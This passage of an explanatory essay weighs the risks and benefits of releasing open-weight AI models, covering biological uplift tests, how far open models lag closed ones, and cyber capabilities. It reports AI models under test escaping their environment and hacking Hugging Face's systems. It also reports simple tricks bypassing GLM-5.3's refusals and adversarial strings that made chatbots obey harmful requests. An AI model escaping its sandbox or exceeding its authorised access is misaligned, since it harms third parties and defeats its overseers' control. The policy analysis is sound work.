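In September 2026 Anthropic applied the same thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5, and its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's web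 page *Claude Mythos 5.2* nevertheless acknowledges that people could misuse abilities of this kind in biology to create dangerous weapons.

Anthropic's caution is compatible with the results of the laboratory trial. In 2025 the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would provide meaningful help, and Opus 4 was among the models that participants used. The trial did not show that these models helped beginners finish, but its results were also consistent with a doubling of the share who did. A developer that "treats" a model as having reached a threshold is taking a precaution under uncertainty. Later models such as Opus 5.5 are also considerably stronger than any in the trial.

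Reflection AI used a different standard. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially increase the danger compared with similar open-weight models. It also considered the practical barriers an attacker would face. A very capable model can pass this standard if similar ones are already public, which is the problem Wallace and colleagues raised about comparing each release with its predecessors. Beam scored higher than its rivals on the test about dangerous pathogens, but by less than a percentage point.

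When a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic puts filters around the hosted model, but if the weights were published, users could run the model without them. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones after a delay, so help that developers now offer only behind filters may later be available without them.

### Biological design tools

Most of the evidence concerns models that work mainly with text. Biological design tools learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict how molecules will behave or propose new ones. Scientists use them to develop medicines, and many of the tools are free to download. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argues that text models might give more people the abilities experts already have, while design tools might give experts abilities that nobody had before. Uplift trials with beginners are therefore little evidence about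 design tools, which are more relevant to the novel weapons that CB-2 covers.

Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving viruses out of such a tool's training data can be undone with few resources. Someone still has to make and test the predicted molecule. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI systems for biology that combine conversation with specialised analysis and make fewer of the sequence errors that held back participants in their study. A general model that can operate design software could give less experienced people access to tools that now require training.

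### What the studies leave unmeasured

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and no comparable public trial has tested the models released since. One open-weight model was already close to the models in that trial. On outside biology tests, the altered version of gpt-oss-120b that Wallace and colleagues built roughly equalled o3, which participants used. The open-weight models of late 2026 are newer still. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials intended for more capable models than Beam.

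Trained users are another gap. A biologist can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers, and may already have a laboratory. Biologists need less help than beginners, but the help they get may be more useful. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case shows that concern about misuse extends beyond beginners, but not that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude made a difference. If the scientists had been running an open-weight model, its developer would probably not have known how they were using it.

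AI's help may matter most in long projects. The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants received their equipment and materials and worked on separate tasks, while an attacker would have to obtain the supplies and combine the tasks into one process. But participants also had at most 156 hours, and an attacker could spend years on the attempt, work with others and switch to better models as they appeared. The AI group got further through most of the steps but did not finish more often, and eight weeks was too short to find out whether that extra progress would eventually have led to more completed projects.

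## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

When released, the best open-weight models match closed models that are two to ten months old. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and count time differently. This delay, called the release lag, is roughly how much warning governments and companies get before an ability becomes available without a hosted service's filters.

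### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag on that day |
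|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on this index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. Raschka gives no separate figure for Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model.

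In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) measured the lag separately on each benchmark. They set thresholds, usually at every 5% of the score, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 reached on 20 January 2025. That lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months, matches Raschka's finding.

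Both methods measure the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model can match. They don't predict when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, which is what a defender would most like to know. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the full lag is longer.

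### Why the answers differ

The measured lag can double depending on the benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, Ihle and colleagues found a lag of four to six months where test questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or tune their models to do well on familiar tests. But the private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to one of the private tests, which may have raised the scores of closed models. Ihle and colleagues suspect the lag on real work is longer than on any benchmark, though they call this speculation.

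The lag is shorter on an index that averages many tests. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put it at about three months (*Open-weight models*). For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Comparisons over several years are harder still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. An old test that every strong model now passes would show no lag between open and closed models, even if one exists.

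The lag also depends on the ability being tested. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 54.4% to 78.0%.

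Open-weight models are strong at coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers choose results that favour them, but Artificial Analysis also placed Kimi K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra on its main index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). An open-weight model can therefore trail the frontier overall and still beat a leading American company's flagship model.

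### Cyber abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber abilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes mainly from The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker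 evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is stronger evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to banks. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. It never gained full control of the target program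 in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new and better protected networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 came out in June and the Kimi weights in November, a lag of about five months. That is more than twice the 64 days that Raschka found for Kimi on a general index. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. Defenders nevertheless face more capable open-weight models now than they did then.

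Lyptus Research put the lag in hacking ability at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete, and found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag therefore means that open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. Epoch AI's latest estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

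Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cyber ability than in overall ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and a newer one, from February 2026, in cyber ability. Because estimates disagree in this way, a difference of a month or two between them means little.

### Why biology may be different

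A lag measured in hacking or coding may not hold for biology. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to draw conclusions about other abilities. Developers can train a model on a great many coding or hacking attempts because a computer can check whether a program runs or an exploit works, whereas checking a laboratory method requires doing the experiment. The lag in practical biology could therefore be longer, if closed developers have better access to expert feedback. But it could also be shorter, because much biological knowledge is in published papers that every developer can use.

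OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, 111 days after it released o3, a closed model. A version of gpt-oss-120b altered by Wallace and colleagues scored about as well as o3 on external biology tests. This gives only a rough estimate of the lag, because it compares one pair of models from one company and the tests were mostly written questions. An earlier closed model may also have scored as well as o3, which would make the lag longer.

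A model's usefulness to an attacker also depends on how often it refuses requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. A somewhat less capable model that refuses less often may therefore be more useful.

### How much time a restriction buys

If a rule stops the leading open-weight developer from publishing a model, and the next developer not bound by the rule is *d* months behind the leader, the model's abilities become freely available about *d* months later. For example, if the leader is five months behind the closed frontier and the next unbound developer is ten months behind it, *d* is 5.

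| | No rule | Leading open developer bound |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model reaches the ability | 1 January | 1 January |
| An open-weight model reaches it | 1 June | 1 November |
| Time to prepare | 5 months | 10 months |
| Cost of a task that costs $1,000 in June | $1,000 | About $340 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Over five months, the cost falls by a factor of 13^(5/12), or about 2.9, so an ability that costs $1,000 in June costs about $340 in November. The price would fall about as much without the rule, but attackers who can pay $1,000 would start in June, and poorer ones would follow as the price dropped. Under the rule, nobody can use open weights for the task until November, when everyone who can pay $340 can start at once. Defenders gain five months but lose the early period in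 which few attackers could afford the ability.

The delay *d* depends on which developers the rule binds. In early December 2026, a rule binding only American developers would have caused no delay at the top of Raschka's index, because Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone could already download. A rule binding only Chinese developers would have caused a delay of about three months, the gap Raschka measured between the leading Chinese and American models. If the rule bound both countries, the delay would depend on developers elsewhere, such as Mistral. In biology the delay could be close to zero, since the five best open-weight models scored almost the same in Reflection AI's comparison on dangerous pathogens.

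*d* is not fixed either. Some developers build on the leader's published weights, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's, so a rule that binds the leader would slow them too. Others can catch up by distilling closed models, a practice American developers want to stop. New abilities still arrive at the same rate as before, each *d* months late.

The largest open-weight models need dozens of specialised chips, so attackers without that hardware must wait longer, until smaller models catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A rule aimed only at the largest models would therefore have to cover smaller ones over time to keep restricting the same abilities.

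### Using the time to prepare

The adaptation period is the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a closed model and its spread to anyone who wants it. This delay is useful if defenders can act during it. Developers can meanwhile give the closed model to people who protect software or public health.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had similar abilities by September, and simple tricks got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but the number of flaws found is good evidence that a few months of restricted access can help defenders. Z.AI also gave GLM-5.3 to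 selected security partners first, so a developer who plans to release a model's weights can still give defenders a short time to adapt.

A security fix protects users only once they install it, so publishing it before then can help attackers first. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A software company could close much of this gap within months by sending out fixes as soon as it publishes them, but replacing old hospital equipment or factory controls that no longer receive updates takes years.

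Skilled staff are also scarce. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert (2026) described security teams as strained in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off, and he took the strain as a sign that the system was working. But teams already at their limit can't make full use of extra months, and training more people takes longer than five months.

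Biological defences take longer to deploy than software patches. In a few months, DNA suppliers could update the lists they use to screen orders, and hospitals could buy masks and rehearse for an outbreak. Laws that make every supplier screen its orders, better ventilation in public buildings and new vaccine factories usually take years. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and developers could start only because they knew which virus they were fighting. A five-month delay would have covered less than half of that time.

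## Should the release of capable models be restricted?

Hardly anyone in the public dispute wants to ban open-weight models altogether. In July 2026 technology companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to prohibit such models or restrict them prematurely. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the eventual number of signatories at 235. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic, which had not signed, that models without dangerous abilities are a public good and that his company had never sought a ban. He asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the most capable models, and about whether a government should be able to block a release based on test results.

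Researchers could settle parts of this disagreement, such as whether a model helps attackers more than defenders, but not how much risk of a rare catastrophe a society should accept to avoid depending on a few companies.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats.

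1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, either by making a new harm possible or by overwhelming those defences.
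5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in two cases. They judged the risk to be low for attackers using AI to find flaws in software. Attackers already had free automated tools for this in 2024, defenders used the same tools, and the team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop or even a phone, and get around any safeguards.

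The 2024 judgement about software flaws rested on an assumption, stated under the sixth step, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. An assessment of marginal risk applies only to a particular moment, and this one is out of date because open-weight models could build working exploits by late 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. The studies had also covered different steps, which helps explain why researchers disagreed so sharply.

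### A biological case

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is slightly better at biology than any existing open-weight model. The six steps might look like this:

| Step | The case |
|---|---|
| Threat | A few people with laboratory training and a modest budget try to recreate a known pandemic virus |
| Existing risk | Scientific papers and existing models already offer much of the information, but such attacks have been very rare |
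| Existing defences | Some DNA suppliers screen orders, police look for plots, and health services respond to outbreaks |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No public trial has tested trained people with a new open-weight model |
| Ease of defence | Suppliers can update their screening within months, but new vaccines and better ventilation take longer |
| Uncertainty | Lack of information may not be what stops such a group, and nobody knows how many groups would try |

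The fourth row is the weakest. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack, and noted that information may not be the main barrier. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial make a very large benefit to beginners unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. None of these studies measured what the new model would add for the group in the table.

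The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. In an invented example, the group's chance of success is 1.0% with the internet alone, 2.0% with the best open-weight model already available, and 2.2% with the new one. The new release adds 0.2 percentage points, while all open-weight releases together have added 1.2. Keeping the new model closed would prevent only the 0.2-point increase, because the group could still use the older model.

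How much a 0.2-percentage-point increase in the chance of success matters depends on how many groups try and how much harm a success would do. If ten groups tried and each success killed a million people, the release would add 10 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths. If one group tried and a success killed 100 people, it would add 0.2. Nobody has good estimates of either the number of groups or the harm, so people who agree on a model's marginal risk can still disagree about whether to release it.

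Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to determine whether a model should be released. It does not compare the benefits of a release with its risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Irreversibility and low marginal risk

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not publish some highly capable models, at least initially, partly because nobody can undo a release. Publishing might become safe once society had better defences. Waiting protects against possible harm, but it also prevents people from using the model in the meantime.

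The best reply is that this insurance adds little protection when a similar model is already public. Many supporters of open release would rather act once harm appears. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a similar view of biology in an August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, that this has rarely become a serious problem, and that policy should change if harmful cases begin to appear.

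Scott Alexander made a fuller case for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects open-weight models to be unsustainable in the long run, but thinks governments seldom prepare for disasters and react strongly after them. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax attack that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will then act. He also points out that the median death toll for non-state incidents in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks is zero.

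Alexander admits that his plan could fail because biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack may become possible before a small one has served as a warning. After a first attack, a government could stop the next release, but models already published would still be available, and some might be stronger than the one the attackers used. Investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped, and no provider would have records if the attackers ran the model on their own computers.

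Small risks can also add up over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out. If each release raised the chance of a successful attack by a tenth, eight releases would roughly double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. They also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk. Better measurements could show how much risk has accumulated, but people would still have to decide, based on their values, whether to give up sure benefits now to guard against an attack that may never happen.

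### Attackers and defenders

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Zuckerberg illustrates this with the example of a superintelligent hacker. He argues that if only one person had one, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone did, people would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the world would be more secure than it is now.

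A break-in disclosed in July 2026 gives this argument some support. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with their refusals reduced, the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. The attacking models had no such restrictions. According to Zuckerberg, Hugging Face relied on open-weight models to patch vulnerabilities.

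This is good evidence that safeguards can hamper defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a provider could give vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions. Mishcon de Reya favours tiered access of this kind. But a company under attack may have no time to apply, and a provider can withdraw access when it likes.

The signatories also compare open-weight models with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect and repair the code. This comparison treats a model both as a product with flaws of its own and as a tool for finding flaws in other things.

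Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way, so finding a fault in a model does not necessarily reveal its cause. Seger and colleagues add that a software patch usually protects the person who installs it, while a safety patch for a model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability will keep the old version. Studying an open-weight model can expose faults in closed ones. In 2023 researchers used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that made chatbots obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

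A model used as a tool helps defenders only if they can fix the weaknesses it finds. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed five factors for judging whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. The table follows Seger and colleagues in applying these factors to ordinary software and published models, and also applies them to viruses.

| Factor | A flaw in software | A flaw in a published model | The human body's vulnerability to a virus |
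|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Less often, because the weights make flaws easier to find | Partly, because scientists publish much of the knowledge |
| Who can use the knowledge? | Skilled attackers and defenders | People with technical skill and enough computing power | Attackers with a laboratory; defenders with scientists and a health system |
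| Can many people look for a solution? | Yes | Yes, but the research is slow and expensive | Only specialised laboratories and companies |
| Is there a good solution? | Usually, a patch | Often only a partial one | Sometimes, after drug or vaccine trials |
| Does the solution reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | Only people who choose the new version | Only after manufacture and delivery to whole populations |

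Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publication would increasingly favour attackers as models became more capable. They also somewhat overstate how well defenders fare in software, because companies that build on open-source code often fail to install patches.

The argument that open models help defenders is therefore strongest in cybersecurity and weakest in biology. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could let attackers quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not make anyone immune in the meantime. His concern is about future models, and no public study has shown that current ones give attackers this ability.

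Zuckerberg proposes different measures for biology than for hacking. For biology, he wants governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials and to approve new treatments faster. In an earlier article he argued for broad access to help with cybersecurity, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). His remaining argument for open release in biology is that faster science will eventually produce better defences. That may well be true, but an attack could come before those defences are ready.

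Amodei thinks rigorous testing before release should settle whether a model favours attackers or defenders. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the balance also depends on how quickly hospitals will buy equipment and software companies will repair their products, which the tests cannot measure.

### Public scrutiny and loss of control

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas many independent teams can test an open one. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists need lasting access to the same model to repeat an experiment, and that closed developers regularly retire old models. But some research, such as work on bias, also requires the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release.

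Developers can provide some of this scrutiny without publishing weights. Seger and colleagues suggest outside audits, rewards for people who report dangerous behaviour, and access that lets researchers fine-tune a hosted model. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that researchers can also examine a model's internals without the developer putting the weights online. These arrangements have weaknesses. A developer might choose a friendly auditor, and weights shared with selected researchers can leak, as happened in 2023 within about a week of Meta releasing its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. OpenAI's early trial of rewards drew more than 1,500 submissions, but few contained anything its own testers had not already found.

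"Loss of control" can mean that a developer no longer controls how people use a model, or that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Open release clearly causes the first, but its effect on the second is uncertain. Tse and colleagues left the second out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

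Zuckerberg thinks open release makes loss of control less likely. In his view, many AI agents serving different people would keep one another in check, and the greatest danger would come from leading companies keeping powerful models to themselves. This assumes that the agents stay under their users' control and do not share the same faults, which people worried about loss of control tend to doubt. Alexander gives a more modest reason for calm. If developers learn to control closed models, those models could help people prepare before open-weight models become equally dangerous.

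The Hugging Face break-in shows that closed weights do not prevent such accidents. OpenAI did not notice the problem for around ten days, according to Mishcon de Reya. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model also hacked another company, days before the essay appeared. But OpenAI could still switch its model off, which no developer could do with published weights. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to a reporter's notes that Mowshowitz reproduces.

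### Concentrated power and the spread of dangerous abilities

Zuckerberg's central argument is that superintelligence should be spread widely so that individuals, companies and governments can check one another's power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would decide cases more fairly.

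The example works because the two lawyers argue against each other before a judge. It applies less well to harms where one side's abilities do not cancel the other's. For example, having an expert virologist on call does little to protect a person from a stranger who has one too. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors with less. Time reported that Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would use open models to stay in power.

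Concentration is still a real danger. A few companies that control the best models can decide how everyone else may use them, and a fault in a widely used model affects all its users at once. With open weights, other developers can choose different rules. However, Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to do little to reduce concentration in chips. A person who can download a huge model but cannot afford the hardware to run it still depends on a hosting company.

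Restricting weights would not remove the most dangerous concentrations of power. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for military dominance or repression, and he points out that such a government could train its model in secret. Mowshowitz fears that open release could itself concentrate power further. He argues that if dangerous abilities spread too far, governments will respond with intrusive surveillance, leaving people less free than if the model had been withheld.

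Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain if governments examine open-weight models more strictly. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that several policies in Zuckerberg's essay would help Meta, including legal protection for distillation, which would let Meta learn from the leading companies' models. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims. They do not settle whether to fear a powerful company more than a stranger with a powerful model, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

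### Independence, competition and security

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that actions by the government and Anthropic that month demonstrated their power over access to AI. A hospital or ministry that had built its work on a hosted model could lose it because of a decision made in another country. If it had downloaded the model's weights, it could keep using that version.

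That independence is limited, because an organisation that cannot train its own models still relies on others for new ones. If a foreign developer stops publishing weights, users can keep its old models indefinitely but may fall further behind.

Restricting open weights could also remove practical benefits. Mishcon de Reya describes lawyers and other professionals who use local models for confidential material. Security testers use them for authorised work that commercial services regularly refuse. The signatories expect open weights to increase competition, lower prices and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. These benefits are plausible, but Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that their size was largely undocumented.

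In the United States, the argument about competition is also about China. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares open-weight models with Linux, the free operating system on which much of the internet runs. He argues that if the United States restricts them, developers will build the next generation of software on foreign models. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's lead. But he also says that competitors copy innovations within months, and publishing a leading model's weights would give rivals the finished product at once.

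Amodei does not think banning American businesses from using Chinese models would improve security. Legitimate businesses are unlikely to misuse the models, and everyone else could still use them, so the ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He would rather restrict China's access to advanced chips and act against large-scale distillation, which would slow the development of dangerous models.

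### Is mandatory testing a ban in disguise?

In his full headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Critics have two main reasons for thinking that mandatory testing would amount to a ban.

One concern about restrictions is cost, because a large company can pay for tests, lawyers and outside auditors more easily than a small team can. Some duties would be almost impossible for any open-weight developer to meet, such as responsibility for everything users later do with the model. Amodei proposes testing only sufficiently capable models and exempting weaker ones, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. A fixed threshold would also cover more developers each year, as small teams became able to build what only the largest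 companies can build now.

The other reason is harder to answer. Alexander notes that Anthropic supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The best open-weight models would then soon fail Anthropic's test. The test would also be harder on open developers, because only closed developers can rely on filters and monitoring to make a dangerous model acceptable.

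Mowshowitz accepts this consequence. He argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophes. If a model is dangerous enough and nobody can make its safeguards last, a mandatory test prevents its release. The test still differs from a ban on all open-weight models, because developers can release models that pass and change those that fail. One such change might be to leave dangerous knowledge out of the published version, if methods for doing this come to work on frontier models.

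Tse and colleagues describe how such a system could work. Developers can publish the weights of models in a green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even after tampering. Models in a yellow zone get a restricted or gradual release, for instance to vetted researchers. For models in a red zone, developers suspend release and reassess the risk. Evaluation is most intensive for models that exceed the best closed ones and light for those well behind them.

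Z.AI followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3. It gave security partners early access, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that testing need not end in a ban. But the process was voluntary, and the developer made the final decision. Simple tricks often got past the published model's refusals, so a stricter examiner might have stopped the release.

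Whether a test amounts to a ban therefore depends largely on the pass mark, and each obvious way of setting it has a drawback. A limit on absolute risk could stop a developer from publishing a model no more dangerous than one already available, which would hurt competition and add little safety. A limit on marginal risk would let that developer publish but would also reward whoever had released the first dangerous model, since everyone else could then match it. A regulator could combine the two by allowing releases that add nothing to what is already public and applying an absolute limit to the rest, but this would work only if it could stop the first dangerous release.

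### Can anyone enforce a restriction?

A restriction is easiest to enforce before a model's weights are published. Few companies can train a frontier model, and governments know who they are and can fine them or make them liable for harm. After publication, a government would have to find every copy to enforce the restriction.

Smaller models are harder to control. Kapoor and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models used to make fake sexual pictures, because many run on ordinary phones and laptops. But they thought authorities could act against the pictures themselves and against people who distribute versions of the models tailored to making them. Similarly, a government that could not remove a general model from circulation might still pursue people who publish versions altered to help with weapons.

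Mishcon de Reya doubts that keeping weights closed can do more than delay access to capable models. A restriction does little against anyone who can steal a model or pay to train one, and the firm expects theft to become easier and open alternatives to improve. It regards control of computing hardware as the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable while software can spread at almost no cost. To counter hacking, it advises defenders to assume attackers will have the same tools and to build systems that stay secure anyway.

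That advice is harder to follow in biology, because defenders cannot redesign the human body. Even a restriction that many people could evade might be useful there if it kept a dangerous model from attackers who lack the money or skill to get round it.

If one country restricts the release of capable models, developers in another may publish them instead. Zuckerberg cites this as a reason to be cautious about restricting what people can access, while Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it would also be in China's interest.

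## How have developers' positions on open release changed?

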